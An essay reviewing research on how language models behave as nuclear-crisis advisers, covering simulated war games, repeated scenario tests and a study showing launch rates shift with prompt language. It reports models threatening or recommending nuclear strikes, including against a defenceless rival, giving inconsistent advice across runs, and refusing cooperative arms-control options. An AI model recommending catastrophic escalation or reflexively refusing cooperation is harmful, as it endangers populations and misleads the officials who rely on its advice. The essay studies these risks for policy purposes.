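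The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain their behavior. Claude threatened cities in 64 percent of its games but never chose to destroy them, while GPT-5.2's game against itself never reached nuclear use.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that training texts also influence the models' behaviour. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and voice their doubts in private, where models cannot learn from them. This explanation is plausible, but developers do not disclose enough about training for outsiders to test it.

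Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, describes hundreds of simulations that were designed differently from Payne's and produced different results. They covered crises such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. States tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional campaign, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining, and decisive victories were rare. Keay's method required the model to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, which may have made it more cautious. To find out how much the scoring matters, a researcher would have to rerun Payne's games with a compromise scored higher than a narrow win.

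### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues tested models without an opponent or scoring. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models from American and Chinese developers recommended an action from a fixed list. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, added alarming sentences to some versions, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers.

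In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

Payne's 95 percent is much higher partly because it counts whole games rather than single decisions. A game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions on average. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in 47 percent of games. A small risk in each piece of advice can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the opponents, the rules and the models themselves.

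The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

Part of this variation comes from a setting that lets a model vary its wording and choices. An operator could lower that setting and get nearly the same answer each time. But this would hide how close the decision was, and a slightly different report from the field might still change it.

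The recommended action also depended on which state the model was advising. On average, the eight models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this may be sound advice, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample that the researchers read, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

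The difference could still matter if analysts used such a model to simulate their rivals. A model asked by an American team to act as North Korea would be three times as likely to make nuclear threats as one playing the United States. If the team took this as evidence about the real North Korea, it might overestimate the chance of an attack, and states strike pre-emptively because they expect to be attacked.

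Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models.

Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The fixed answer options may have exaggerated such refusals. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

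### Asking in Japanese

The language of a prompt can change a model's answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game. The state's rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and did not mention casualties or ethics. The table shows how often each of four of the nine models launched, as a share of 30 runs, in English and then in Japanese.

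| Model | State is losing | State is level | State is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

Japanese made a large difference only for models that sometimes did not launch in English. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language. When the state was already winning, French cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero and raised Gemini Pro's to 100 percent.

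Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it to do all its reasoning in Japanese. It launched 37 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent when told to reason in English. Since the prompts were otherwise identical, a faulty translation can't explain the gap. But the launch rate for the English prompt had been 40 percent without any instruction about reasoning, so adding one sentence telling the model to reason in English, the language it was already using, more than doubled the rate.

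The target was defenceless, so the experiment measures restraint and not deterrence. It also doesn't cover Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Urdu or Korean, which matter more for nuclear command than Japanese does. But it shows that a government could wrongly predict how a rival's software will behave if it questions the same model in its own language instead of the rival's.

### What a rival could predict

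A threat deters only if the rival can predict that crossing the line will be more dangerous than respecting it. The rival does not need to be certain, so even a model that only sometimes recommends a nuclear response could support a threat.

The models' advice often varied for reasons unrelated to what the rival did. A model that is almost as likely to recommend a launch when the rival complies as when it doesn't weakens a threat in the same way as a machine that fires by mistake. Inconsistent advice is therefore a problem for deterrence as well as for safety.

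A rival would also struggle to measure the inconsistency. It can't see the instructions and documents that the other state has given its model, and an update could suddenly change the model's behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that if two parties to an arms control agreement each relied on their own model for decisions, neither could verify that the other's model would avoid a catastrophic escalation.

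Even a model's owner may not know how it will behave. If a model recommends a launch in 10 percent of runs, a five-run test has a 59 percent chance of missing this, and 29 runs are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Tests must also cover circumstances that could change the model's behavior, such as deadlines. Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have judged it the safest of the three models.

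The models tested are general-purpose language models, not launch systems. Their developers have since released newer ones, and the researchers tested them without the data, tools and instructions that a military would add. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that nobody is "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already help to advise human strategists. Most pledges of human control would allow that advice. An official can reject it, which makes the results less alarming, but may also defer to the model or never learn that a second run would have produced different advice.

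### Using models to test theory

Panda and Reddie object to calling these simulations war games. They argue that a war game exists to draw out human judgement, while models playing each other produce data about models. They would rather use the models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and analyse the notes afterwards, while people make the decisions.

This objection is strongest when a researcher treats a model as a substitute for Kennedy or Khrushchev. Payne reports support for Schelling's ideas about commitment, but the models' training data probably included Schelling's books or work that drew on them. The models' references to credibility and resolve are therefore weak evidence that real leaders think that way. Keay says the Taiwan simulations agreed with exercises involving people, but Keay had given the model lessons from earlier war games, so some agreement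 was to be expected.

Simulations are more useful for finding flaws in a theory or plan than for confirming it. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, by Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, describes RAND's prototype crisis simulator, which is meant to flag strategies that misperception or irrational decisions could make riskier than they look, rather than pick good ones. A plan that fails in simulation deserves another look even if the simulated leaders are unrealistic, but success in simulation is much weaker evidence about a plan.

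The other advantage of simulations is that researchers can repeat them. Formal theory predicts what happens when one condition changes, but in real crises several conditions almost always change at once. A researcher could run the same simulated crisis a thousand times with and without an accident, or with and without a working hotline. Payne's tournament included no automated launch system, but a later tournament could let each side switch one on and vary whether the other side finds out in time. Such games could also test whether two weak threats are still more dangerous than two certain ones when the players do not calculate perfectly.
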